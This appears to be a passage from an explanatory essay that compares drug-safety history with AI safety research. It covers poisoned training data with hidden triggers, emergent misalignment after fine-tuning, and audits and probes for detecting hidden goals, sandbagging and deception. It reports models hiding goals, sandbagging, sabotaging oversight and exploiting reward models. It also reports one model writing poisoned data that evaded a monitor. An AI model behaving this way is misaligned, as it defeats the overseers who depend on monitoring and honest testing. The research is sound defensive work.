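Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that checking the training data can fail, just as guessing triggers can. They fine-tuned a small model on poisoned data, meaning examples associated with an unwanted trait and marked by a trigger. The poisoned examples alone had little or no effect, but adding clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, gave the model a hidden response to the trigger.

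In the clearest case, the trait was answering in German and the trigger was the name Michael. The training examples contained only lists of numbers. A model trained on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added enough clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. The rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while answers under an ordinary instruction did not change.

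Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model as an explanation. In simplified form, the strength of the trait is a sum of two contributions:

trait = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

The task and the trigger each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and their weights are *a* and *b*. They always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can establish only that *a* + *b* is large, and it tends to put most of the weight on the task. The trait stays hidden in ordinary conversations because they don't involve the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* must grow to keep *a* + *b* large.

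A reviewer who tested the poisoned examples alone would therefore pass them. This resembles a drug interaction more closely than a trigger in a prompt does, because each ingredient looks harmless and the harm comes from the combination, although here the ingredients combine during training. The models were small, and one learned the German trait from poisoned examples alone when there were enough of them. The experiments establish that the effect exists, but not how large it would be in the training of a leading commercial model.

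### Looking for an unknown trigger

Patients on MAOIs tested the possible triggers unintentionally, because a national diet contains a limited number of common foods and people eat most of them within a few weeks. The reaction with cheese was still not discovered until about eight years after these drugs were first used for depression. Prompts are far more varied than foods. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion possible three-word sequences, and real prompts are much longer.

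Broad triggers, such as anything to do with fishing, are easier to hit by chance. But tyramine occurs naturally in cheese, whereas someone who plants a trigger can choose an obscure one and check that it does not appear in any public test. The harm may also be harder to notice. Rowe's wife had a violent headache within hours, while a customer who receives insecure code may not discover the flaw until someone exploits it.

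Tyramine was useful because all the dangerous cheeses contained it and a laboratory could measure it before anyone became ill. The equivalent in a model would be internal activity that every trigger for a given behaviour produces, and that researchers could measure without waiting for the behaviour. They could then search for inputs that raise that activity, much as chemists tested foods for tyramine.

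*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a possible but limited internal sign of a planted trigger in BERT, a small and much older language model. In versions with a planted trigger, but not in those without one, a few of the components that control which words influence one another concentrated heavily on the trigger words. This pattern appeared only when the text contained the trigger, so testers could use it to detect a trigger in text they already had, but not to work out what to type.

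Such a sign could still protect users if the developer watched for it while the model was running, as researchers hope to do with probes. Similarly, Van den Eynde and colleagues allow patients to try a small portion of a food they are unsure about while measuring their blood pressure.

Knowing how a fault arose can also narrow the search. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had put the poison in the fish recipes. A developer who finds bad examples in its training data can likewise test prompts that share their subject or format. Doctors reason in roughly the same way from the fact that bacteria make tyramine. This approach helps much less when the developer does not know which examples are bad, or when an instruction with the opposite meaning can also act as a trigger.

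## Dopamine receptors and fine-tuned models, side effects explained by mechanism

Tyramine explained a reaction that some patients had after some meals. The stiffness and tremor that antipsychotics cause were far more common and easy to see, but for more than a decade nobody knew why they occurred. The explanation eventually gave doctors a target range for dosing. Fine-tuning a model can have side effects that are just as unexpected, and AI researchers are looking for comparable explanations inside fine-tuned models. This comparison uses the second mapping, in which the model is the brain and fine-tuning is the drug.

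### The puzzle of reserpine and chlorpromazine

In 1952 chemists isolated reserpine from Indian snakeroot. It went on sale as an antipsychotic two years later and calmed patients much as chlorpromazine did. It also made some of them stiff and slow, as in Parkinson's disease. Early reports of the share affected ranged from 5% to 63%, according to *Parkinson’s disease, dopaminergic drugs and the plant world*. Someone who watched only behaviour would have thought the two drugs were of the same kind.

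Reserpine emptied nerve cells' stores of several signalling molecules, including dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin, while chlorpromazine left the amounts in the brain almost unchanged. Researchers knew what reserpine did by the mid-1950s, but then followed false leads about chlorpromazine for about eight years.

The Swedish pharmacologist Arvid Carlsson solved the puzzle. In the late 1950s he found that L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, reversed the stiffness that reserpine caused. Lyman and McCutcheon trace the discovery of dopamine's role as a signalling molecule to this work. In 1963 he and Margit Lindqvist reported that chlorpromazine and haloperidol changed how the brain produced dopamine and related substances, although the stores stayed full. They proposed that the drugs block receptors on the receiving cell and that the sending cell compensates by making more. Both reserpine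 and chlorpromazine therefore weaken dopamine signalling, reserpine by depleting dopamine and chlorpromazine by blocking its receptors.

Three years later the Dutch pharmacologist Jacques van Rossum reported that haloperidol blocks the dopamine receptor in particular, as *Magic Bullets for Mental Disorders* recounts. Nobody had yet isolated such a receptor. *Philip Seeman's contributions to the story of schizophrenia* describes how Seeman set up a laboratory in a Toronto basement to look for it.

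By the mid-1970s, laboratories could measure binding directly. They mixed brain tissue with a radioactive substance that attaches to dopamine receptors, added an antipsychotic, and recorded the concentration at which the drug displaced half of the radioactive substance. A lower concentration meant stronger binding. Antipsychotics that bound strongly to the D2 dopamine receptor generally worked at lower doses in patients.

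This correlation could have arisen even if blocking D2 receptors caused only stiffness and the drugs relieved psychosis in some other way. Doctors who followed Haase's handwriting test raised the dose until the patient showed early signs of stiffness, so they would have given smaller doses of the drugs that bound most strongly in either case. Separating the two effects required measurements in living patients.

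### A range of doses that works

In the late 1980s, positron emission tomography (PET) made it possible to measure an antipsychotic's occupancy, the share of D2 receptors it holds. A doctor injects a trace of a radioactive substance that binds to D2 receptors, and a scanner measures how much of it settles in the brain. If an antipsychotic already holds some of the receptors, the signal is lower, and the size of the drop gives the drug's occupancy.

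*PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* reviews the main studies. Farde and colleagues scanned patients who had already responded to treatment and found that every drug except clozapine occupied more than 70% of dopamine receptors. Later trials were double-blind, and in one of them Kapur and colleagues put the threshold for benefit at 65% occupancy and found a risk of extrapyramidal side effects when occupancy exceeded 78%. Lyman and McCutcheon put the therapeutic range at roughly 60% to 80%.

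These results explain why many psychiatrists believed that a drug must cause stiffness to work. Both effects come from blocking the same receptor, but the benefit begins at a lower occupancy. A patient whose handwriting had shrunk was probably already taking more than the treatment required.

A simple formula relates occupancy to dose:

occupancy = dose / (dose + *D*₅₀)

Here *D*₅₀ is the dose that occupies half of the receptors. Suppose it is 1 mg.

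| Daily dose | Occupancy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 50% | Often too little to work |
| 2 mg | 67% | Within the range |
| 4 mg | 80% | Upper edge of the range |
| 10 mg | 91% | Higher risk of stiffness |
| 20 mg | 95% | Higher risk still, with little added benefit |

Fewer receptors remain free as the dose rises, so increasing it from 4 mg to 20 mg adds only 15 percentage points of occupancy, all above the useful range. Rearranging the formula gives dose = *D*₅₀ × occupancy / (1 − occupancy). Occupancy of 60% to 80% therefore requires a dose of 1.5 mg to 4 mg, so the highest suitable dose is less than three times the lowest.

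Real data fit the formula fairly well. *Neuroimaging Techniques in Differentiating Parkinson's Disease from Drug-Induced Parkinsonism* reports that 5 mg of olanzapine occupied 60% of receptors and 20 mg occupied 83%, with no difference in how well the two doses worked. Based on the 60% figure, the formula predicts 86% occupancy at 20 mg.

*Antipsychotic dose, dopamine D2 receptor occupancy and extrapyramidal side-effects* (Siafis, Wu and colleagues, 2023) checked the upper limit against 110 studies with 37,193 participants. The risk of movement disorders rose substantially once occupancy passed 75–85%. The researchers estimated occupancy from the dose and did not scan these patients, so the boundary is approximate. At 30 mg of haloperidol a day, the odds of movement disorders were about 7.6 times those on placebo. With aripiprazole, the odds were never more than about 1.6 times those on placebo,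 even though the drug occupies many D2 receptors. It is a partial agonist, meaning it weakly activates the receptors it occupies, so occupancy alone does not determine the risk.

The range also varies between patients. For older people it may be only 50–60%, according to *EANM perspective on clinical PET and SPECT imaging in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*. Even so, the range changed what doctors regard as a safe dose. *Molecular Imaging of Dopamine Partial Agonists in Humans* says that brain imaging has affected psychiatric practice most through its use in setting antipsychotic doses. Trials without imaging could have found a good dose for each drug, but they would not have given developers a common target for the next one.

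### Side effects from other receptors

D2 receptors explain only some of the side effects of antipsychotics. *Genetic inference of on-target and off-target side-effects of antipsychotic medications* used human genetic data to link the side effects of six of these drugs to receptors. Of the 44 side effects linked to a receptor, 36 came mainly from receptors that play no known part in the drugs' benefit.

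A drug's whole pattern of binding should therefore help predict its effects. *Data-Driven Taxonomy for Antipsychotic Medication* (McCutcheon, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to sort 27 antipsychotics into four groups, based on 3,325 measurements of how they bind to 42 receptors. One group mainly blocks dopamine receptors and tends to cause stiffness. Another blocks muscarinic receptors, which respond to the signalling molecule acetylcholine, and tends to cause weight gain. This muscarinic group includes both chlorpromazine and clozapine, which the older division into "typical" and "atypical" antipsychotics separates.

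McCutcheon and colleagues then left out one drug at a time and predicted its benefits and side effects from the others. Predictions based on the four new groups were significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.008), while those based on the older classes narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). This is modest evidence that the new groups are better. Predictions based on all 42 receptors were not significantly better than chance, probably because 27 drugs are too few to estimate the influence of so many receptors.

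### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an unexpected side effect of fine-tuning, which they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When they asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs were superior and should enslave humans.

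The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. Evans (2025) describes three controls in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason caused almost none. The third control, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

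The most informative control, in which the request states a reason for the flawed code, suggests that the effect comes from giving such code to a user who does not know about the flaws, not from the code alone. Evans suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to give such answers, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious in general, and nothing in the data counteracts this. This was a plausible account of the behaviour, but the experiments did not examine the model's internals.

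### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into a small number of active features from a very large set, in this case 2.1 million.

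1. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activity rose.
2. They took 1,000 candidates from those that had risen and steered the original model with each one.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They subtracted these features from the misaligned models, which reduced the misbehaviour, and read the texts that activated each feature most.

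The strongest feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm or fiction. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits.

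Steering in both directions tests cause more directly than the 1970s correlation between D2 binding and dose did. Wang and colleagues also found that the rise in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. They had used many of the same models to choose the feature, however, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Two other results are better evidence that the toxic-persona feature can reveal side effects that ordinary tests miss. With 5% bad training data, the feature was already more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Another model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, also scored 0%, but the feature had become more active. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

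Different features also had different effects, somewhat as different receptors do. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature caused factual errors. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice, and those models gave more absurd answers. That comparison used one training run per dataset, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature.

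The remedy did not require any of this knowledge. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a repair may hide the misbehaviour without removing it.

### Forecasting side effects before training

Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune a model before they could examine it. Anthropic's persona vectors, also published in 2025, can be used to check the data before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to compute one. The researcher starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not. Subtracting the model's average internal activity on the second group from that on the first gives a direction, *v*.

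To screen a dataset, the developer compares each training answer with the answer that the model would have given itself:

shift = average of (activity on training answer − activity on own answer) · *v*

When *v* has length 1, the product is the distance along the direction. If the shift is large and positive, training on this data may strengthen the trait. This measurement is the closest AI counterpart to a binding study, which a drug company can run before anyone takes the compound.

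In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found another early signal. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

Forecasts can also work without internal measurements. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster in which one AI model reads samples of a dataset and reports any harmful patterns. A simple statistical model then combines scores based on this report with how often the fault has appeared in other models and how often the target model already showed it. The forecaster was tested on stronger models and datasets that it had not seen. Given a random case in which the fault appeared and another in which it did not, it assigned the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%,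 and leading models that only read the data and gave a forecast scored between 48% and 65%.

The most useful signal was how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, which fits the idea of a general persona. The study measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and filtering real training data with these signals did not clearly help in open conversations. The result still seriously challenges the case for examining a model's internals, because a method based on internal activity should at least do better than careful reading of the data.

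Careful reading can fail, however, when someone designs the data to look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after repeated practice against the monitor, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. An internal check might do better, since several of the features that Wang and colleagues found respond to fiction, but it might also flag many harmless stories.

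### Why fine-tuning has no safe dose

For a drug, the formula converts a dose in milligrams into receptor occupancy, which predicts both benefit and harm. Fine-tuning has several quantities that resemble a dose, but none of them converts into a measure that predicts both.

The share of bad examples in the training data does not reliably predict misalignment. The share needed to cause it was much higher for code than for health advice, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can strengthen a hidden fault. Ratings of how harmful the examples look are not a reliable predictor either. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of bad data.

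| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most explicitly harmful data caused less than a third as much misalignment as the medical advice, though each figure comes from a single training seed.

The method of training mattered too. The table shows results from full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Many developers prefer LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added numbers. Training on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In a separate series, the smallest LoRA version produced 10.4% and the largest 1.3%, so the smaller intervention had the larger side effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a method with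 little capacity relies on the existing persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can learn just the narrow task. They saw this pattern in the 32-billion-parameter model but not in two smaller ones.

Blocking the persona can also increase misalignment. In a smaller Qwen model, Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions left them at 15–19%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering. Nerve cells also compensate when an antipsychotic blocks their receptors, as Carlsson and Lindqvist proposed, but the drug still reduces the signal overall. Anthropic's preventive method instead adds the persona vector during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction.

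Steering a finished model has a clearer dose, but forecasts of its side effects are not precise enough to set a limit. Ong and colleagues say that their forecasting method does not give calibrated effect sizes. It was also worse at finding the largest effects than simply knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering.

### From one model to another

A binding study is useful because the D2 receptor is essentially the same protein in every patient. Research on whether misaligned models share a direction has given mixed results. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on different bad data converged on a common direction for general misalignment.

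Drake and Eberstadt found much less in common. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, after correcting for patterns common to all of the model's activity. Repeating the training on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The cosine was 0.27 between code and medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs of datasets. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the direction from the code model did not have this effect.

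A direction did transfer between two models with the same original training but different later training. Adding it to the second model produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is real but small, and transfer between models with a shared origin is a much easier test than transfer to another company's model.

Other traits may carry over even less well. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 fine-tuned versions of one small model, each trained towards a different trait. About half of the change in each version's internal activity was common to all 24, and traits with opposite effects on behaviour did not produce opposite internal changes. Six groups of traits went together in behaviour, but only the empathy group was also recognisable in the internal activity. A developer who finds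 a useful direction in one model therefore has to measure it again in the next and check that it still affects the same behaviour.

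## Terfenadine and tests of a model's internal activity

Receptor occupancy helped doctors choose doses of antipsychotics that were already in use. From the late 1990s, drug companies began to abandon compounds because of a laboratory measurement of their effect on a potassium channel in the heart, even when the compounds had harmed nobody. This measurement became important because of terfenadine, an antihistamine. In the first mapping, where the AI model is the drug, the counterpart would be a reading of the model's internal activity that could stop a release even after good behavioural results.

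### Terfenadine and grapefruit juice

Terfenadine went on sale in 1982 and relieved allergies without making people drowsy. In autumn 1989, doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, described the first recognised case of torsades de pointes in someone taking it, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. Torsades is a fast, unstable rhythm of the heart's lower chambers that can kill within minutes. Doctors already knew that some heart-rhythm drugs caused it and monitored patients who were starting those drugs, but they had not done so for patients starting an allergy pill.

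As with antidepressants and cheese, the harm usually required a second substance. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how companies predict human doses, explains that the enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts most terfenadine into fexofenadine before it reaches the general circulation. Fexofenadine relieves the allergy without the same effect on the heart. The antifungal drug ketoconazole, the antibiotic erythromycin and grapefruit juice inhibit the enzyme, so terfenadine itself builds up in the blood. Animals that received terfenadine alone broke it down efficiently, as most people did, and companies had no routine test for its effect on heart rhythm.

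*Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* notes that liver disease or an overdose could also raise the level of terfenadine. After the FDA approved fexofenadine as a safer alternative, it asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine, which left the market in 1998. Johnson & Johnson withdrew a similar antihistamine, astemizole, about a year later.

### The hERG channel and the safety margin

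A heartbeat depends on charged particles crossing the membranes of heart muscle cells. *Mechanisms, Risk Factors, and Management of Acquired Long QT Syndrome* describes the sequence. Sodium rushes into the cell and starts the beat. Calcium then enters slowly while potassium leaves, and the balance between the two flows holds the voltage at a plateau. When the outflow of potassium exceeds the inflow of calcium, the cell recovers in time for the next beat.

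Much of the potassium that ends the plateau leaves through the hERG channel, a protein that forms a pore in the membrane. A drug that blocks this channel delays the cell's electrical recovery. The delay appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a longer QT interval, the time the lower chambers take to activate and recover. During a long recovery, electrical impulses can arise too early and set off torsades.

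Separate genetic evidence gave researchers good reason to think that blocking the hERG channel causes the arrhythmia and does not merely accompany it. *Early identification of hERG liability in drug discovery programs* recounts that some families carry mutations in the hERG gene and have long QT intervals and torsades without taking any drug.

To judge the risk from a compound, pharmacologists compare two concentrations:

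safety margin = IC₅₀ / free concentration in blood

The IC₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half of the channels. The free concentration includes only drug that is not bound to blood proteins, because only unbound drug can reach the channel. If a drug has an IC₅₀ of 300 nM (nanomolar) and a free concentration of 5 nM, its margin, the ratio of the two, is 60. If a second drug blocks the first drug's breakdown and its free concentration rises twentyfold, to 100 nM, the margin falls to 3.

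The formula for dopamine receptors also roughly estimates the share of channels blocked, as concentration / (concentration + IC₅₀). In this example the share rises from about 2% to 25%. But this estimate depends heavily on the IC₅₀, and *New Insights into Ion Channels* gives published values for terfenadine from 31 to 300 nM.

| IC₅₀ | Free concentration | Safety margin | Channels blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
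| 300 nM | 5 nM | 60 | 2% |
| 300 nM | 100 nM | 3 | 25% |
| 31 nM | 5 nM | 6 | 14% |
| 31 nM | 100 nM | 0.3 | 76% |

The concentrations in the table are illustrative, but they show why two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same drug. Fexofenadine's IC₅₀ is more than 100 times terfenadine's, a gap far too large for such disagreements to matter.

The hERG channel also explained an old problem with antipsychotics. Thioridazine reached the American market in 1959. *Two Sudden and Unexpected Deaths of Patients with Schizophrenia* describes a 1964 report of abnormal ECGs in 28 patients who took it, and of two deaths at very high doses. A psychiatrist named Ban then compared three antipsychotics in small groups and found abnormal ECGs in all six patients on thioridazine, three of six on chlorpromazine and one of six on trifluoperazine. He could not persuade the manufacturer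 that this mattered, and it did not change its warning to doctors. Observing patients had therefore revealed the danger decades before anyone measured thioridazine's effect on hERG. The later explanation connected those ECGs with terfenadine and gave companies something to measure in new compounds before patients took them.

### A test that rejected too much

The first regulatory document on this risk from non-cardiac drugs appeared in 1997. In 2005, the ICH adopted guideline S7B, which calls for a laboratory hERG test and a study of the QT interval in animals. In the hERG test, technicians add increasing concentrations of the compound to cells engineered to make the human channel and record how far the current falls.

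A company can drop a compound after this test without seeing an abnormal heartbeat. Derakhchan and colleagues judge that hERG screening effectively eliminated the risk of approving drugs that could cause torsades. But it also flagged drugs that posed no such risk, because it examined only one of the channels that control the heart's recovery.

Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, is the standard example of a drug that blocks hERG but rarely causes torsades. A company relying on the hERG test alone might well reject it. Torsades is rare because verapamil also blocks the calcium channels that keep the cell on its plateau. Less calcium enters, which shortens the plateau and offsets the effect of the slower potassium outflow. Some risk remains, since verapamil appears in lists of drugs implicated in torsades.

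Researchers could recognise this mistake because doctors had already used verapamil in many patients. Developers would have dropped a new compound with the same properties after a bad hERG result, and nobody would have learned that it was safe. Clozapine was nearly dropped in the same way because it did not cause catalepsy.

In 2013, regulators, companies and academic researchers started the CiPA programme (Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay) to replace the single marker with a fuller account of the mechanism. It combines three stages of laboratory and computer work with ECGs from the first human trials.

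1. Technicians measure how the compound affects several electrical currents in heart cells. A study of 30 marketed drugs found that three matter most: the hERG current, the calcium current and a late sodium current.
2. A computer model of a human heart cell combines these effects. One output is the net charge that the main currents carry during a beat.
3. Researchers check the prediction in living human heart cells grown from stem cells, which may reveal an effect that the model leaves out.

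A Japanese group tested the stem-cell method in several laboratories on 60 compounds whose risk of torsades was already known. The method predicted the risk well, and did better when the group used free drug concentrations instead of total ones. In an FDA analysis that drew on 31 applications to begin human trials, tests on the heart cells correctly identified 80% of the drugs that lengthened the QT interval in people and 83% of those that did not. The sample was small, and a long QT interval is only a marker for torsades.

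The ICH added CiPA's methods to its guidance in 2022 as optional follow-up tests. Good results on them can help a company avoid a separate human trial of the QT interval. The hERG test and the animal study are still the core tests, even though a known mechanism accounts for the hERG test's errors. Derakhchan and colleagues know of no published case in which CiPA data determined whether a drug was approved.

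### What access to a model's internals offers

People outside a company need access to its model to look for an AI equivalent of hERG. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access besides black-box access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

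Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box audits fall short. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Auditors also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Some developers object that white-box access could expose their weights to theft. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run any procedure on a model through a secure system without being able to copy it.

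Their case is most convincing for attacks and fine-tuning. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt will push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying prompts by hand. Fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability that the model normally doesn't show. With both methods, the auditor still ends up judging the model's output. Only interpretability could provide an equivalent of the hERG result, and the auditor would need to know which internal measurement matters as well as have permission to take it.

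Queries may be enough to find flaws in simple models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models for predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. In a secondary experiment on two neural networks, access to the weights hardly improved its description of what they computed. But of the problems it reported that could be checked, 60% failed a check fixed in advance, mostly because they were real but small. These models took only 25 clinical variables as input, so an auditor could explore them far more thoroughly than it could explore a language model.

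### The search for planted goals

In a 2025 experiment on access to a language model, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to hide that goal. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

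This result supports Casper and colleagues' general argument, but it is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability. The successful teams had two advantages at once, and searching the training data for suspicious documents requires no understanding of the model's internals. Four teams and one model are also too few to separate the effects of the two advantages.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger, repeatable test. They fine-tuned 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

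| Tool given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. A second AI model writes a wide range of prompts for each, and this variety is why they did best. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

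Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. In one such case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI regulation, and the agent then found the model's hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. The best black-box tools found it in 15. On models with stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered the average success rate by almost four percentage points.

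Honesty steering failed because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent wasted time investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger model might get more from the same tools.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly uneven results in models with planted medical biases. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent recover a bias about race, but steering made a bias about age harder to recover. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect therefore can't assume that adding an internal tool will help.

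In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test) harder to detect by including innocent models. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the other three harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, using transcripts, prompts and internal probes, classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three innocent models. Probes gave better evidence than black-box methods, but the odd habits caused false alarms. The most useful method was fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer, which restored the hidden ability. It sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

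### How often probes are right

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. It is the closest thing AI developers have to a hERG test, because it turns an internal state into a score that can be compared with a threshold. Researchers often summarise its accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

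A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the thresholds people would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe designed to detect false statements by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also accumulate over a long session. If each of 50 neutral turns has an independent 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

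The AgentDecept probe read the internal activity of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed records of what Gemini, the deceiving model, had done. Such a probe can help detect deception that leaves signs in the records, but it has no access to anything Gemini computed and did not express.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors against a requirement fixed in advance, which was to catch at least 80% of bad cases at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. The monitors had AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.93 on two test sets, but both missed the requirement. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reported a more favourable result. Its probe caught 82% of the calls in which an agent leaked information, with the threshold set so that about 5% of comparison calls raised an alarm, though the 95% interval was wide, from 67% to 91%. *The Calls are Coming from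 Inside the Model* (2026) found much higher false-alarm rates for errors in how a model uses its tools.

| Study | What the probe looks for | False alarms | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept* | False statements | 1% of neutral turns | 18.9% |
| *AgentDecept* | False statements | 2% of neutral turns | 56.8% |
| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* | Agent misbehaviour, two test sets | Limit of 5% | 64% and 72% |
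| *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* | Leaks by an agent | About 5% of comparison calls | 82% |
| *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* | Tool errors, models with 70 billion weights | About 34% | 90% |
| *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* | Tool errors, models with about 8 billion weights | 50–60% | 90% |

These rows show that a probe's performance depends on the fault and the threshold, but they don't rank the probes, because they measure different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt alone explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. A single general-purpose probe improved little on the baseline, while probes matched to a known type of deception did much better. A developer who doesn't know what type of deception to expect cannot choose a matching probe in advance.

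Internal activity can still add information. On requests unlike those in its training data, the best monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* caught 70.7% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the rest, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 34. The ratio was about 19 for a monitor that used only observable information and about 3 for the animal studies in Monticello and colleagues' database. The comparison with animal studies favours the probe, because those studies had to predict effects in another species.

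Even that ratio is too low for judging a whole model when the fault is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 leads to misbehaviour. Among 100,000 requests, the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 bad cases and raise about 2,060 false alarms. It would flag 2.13% of all requests, compared with 2.06% if the model never misbehaved. A small error in the estimated false-alarm rate would hide the difference. The monitor could still help choose which sessions a person or a second model should review.

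### Internal evidence in release decisions

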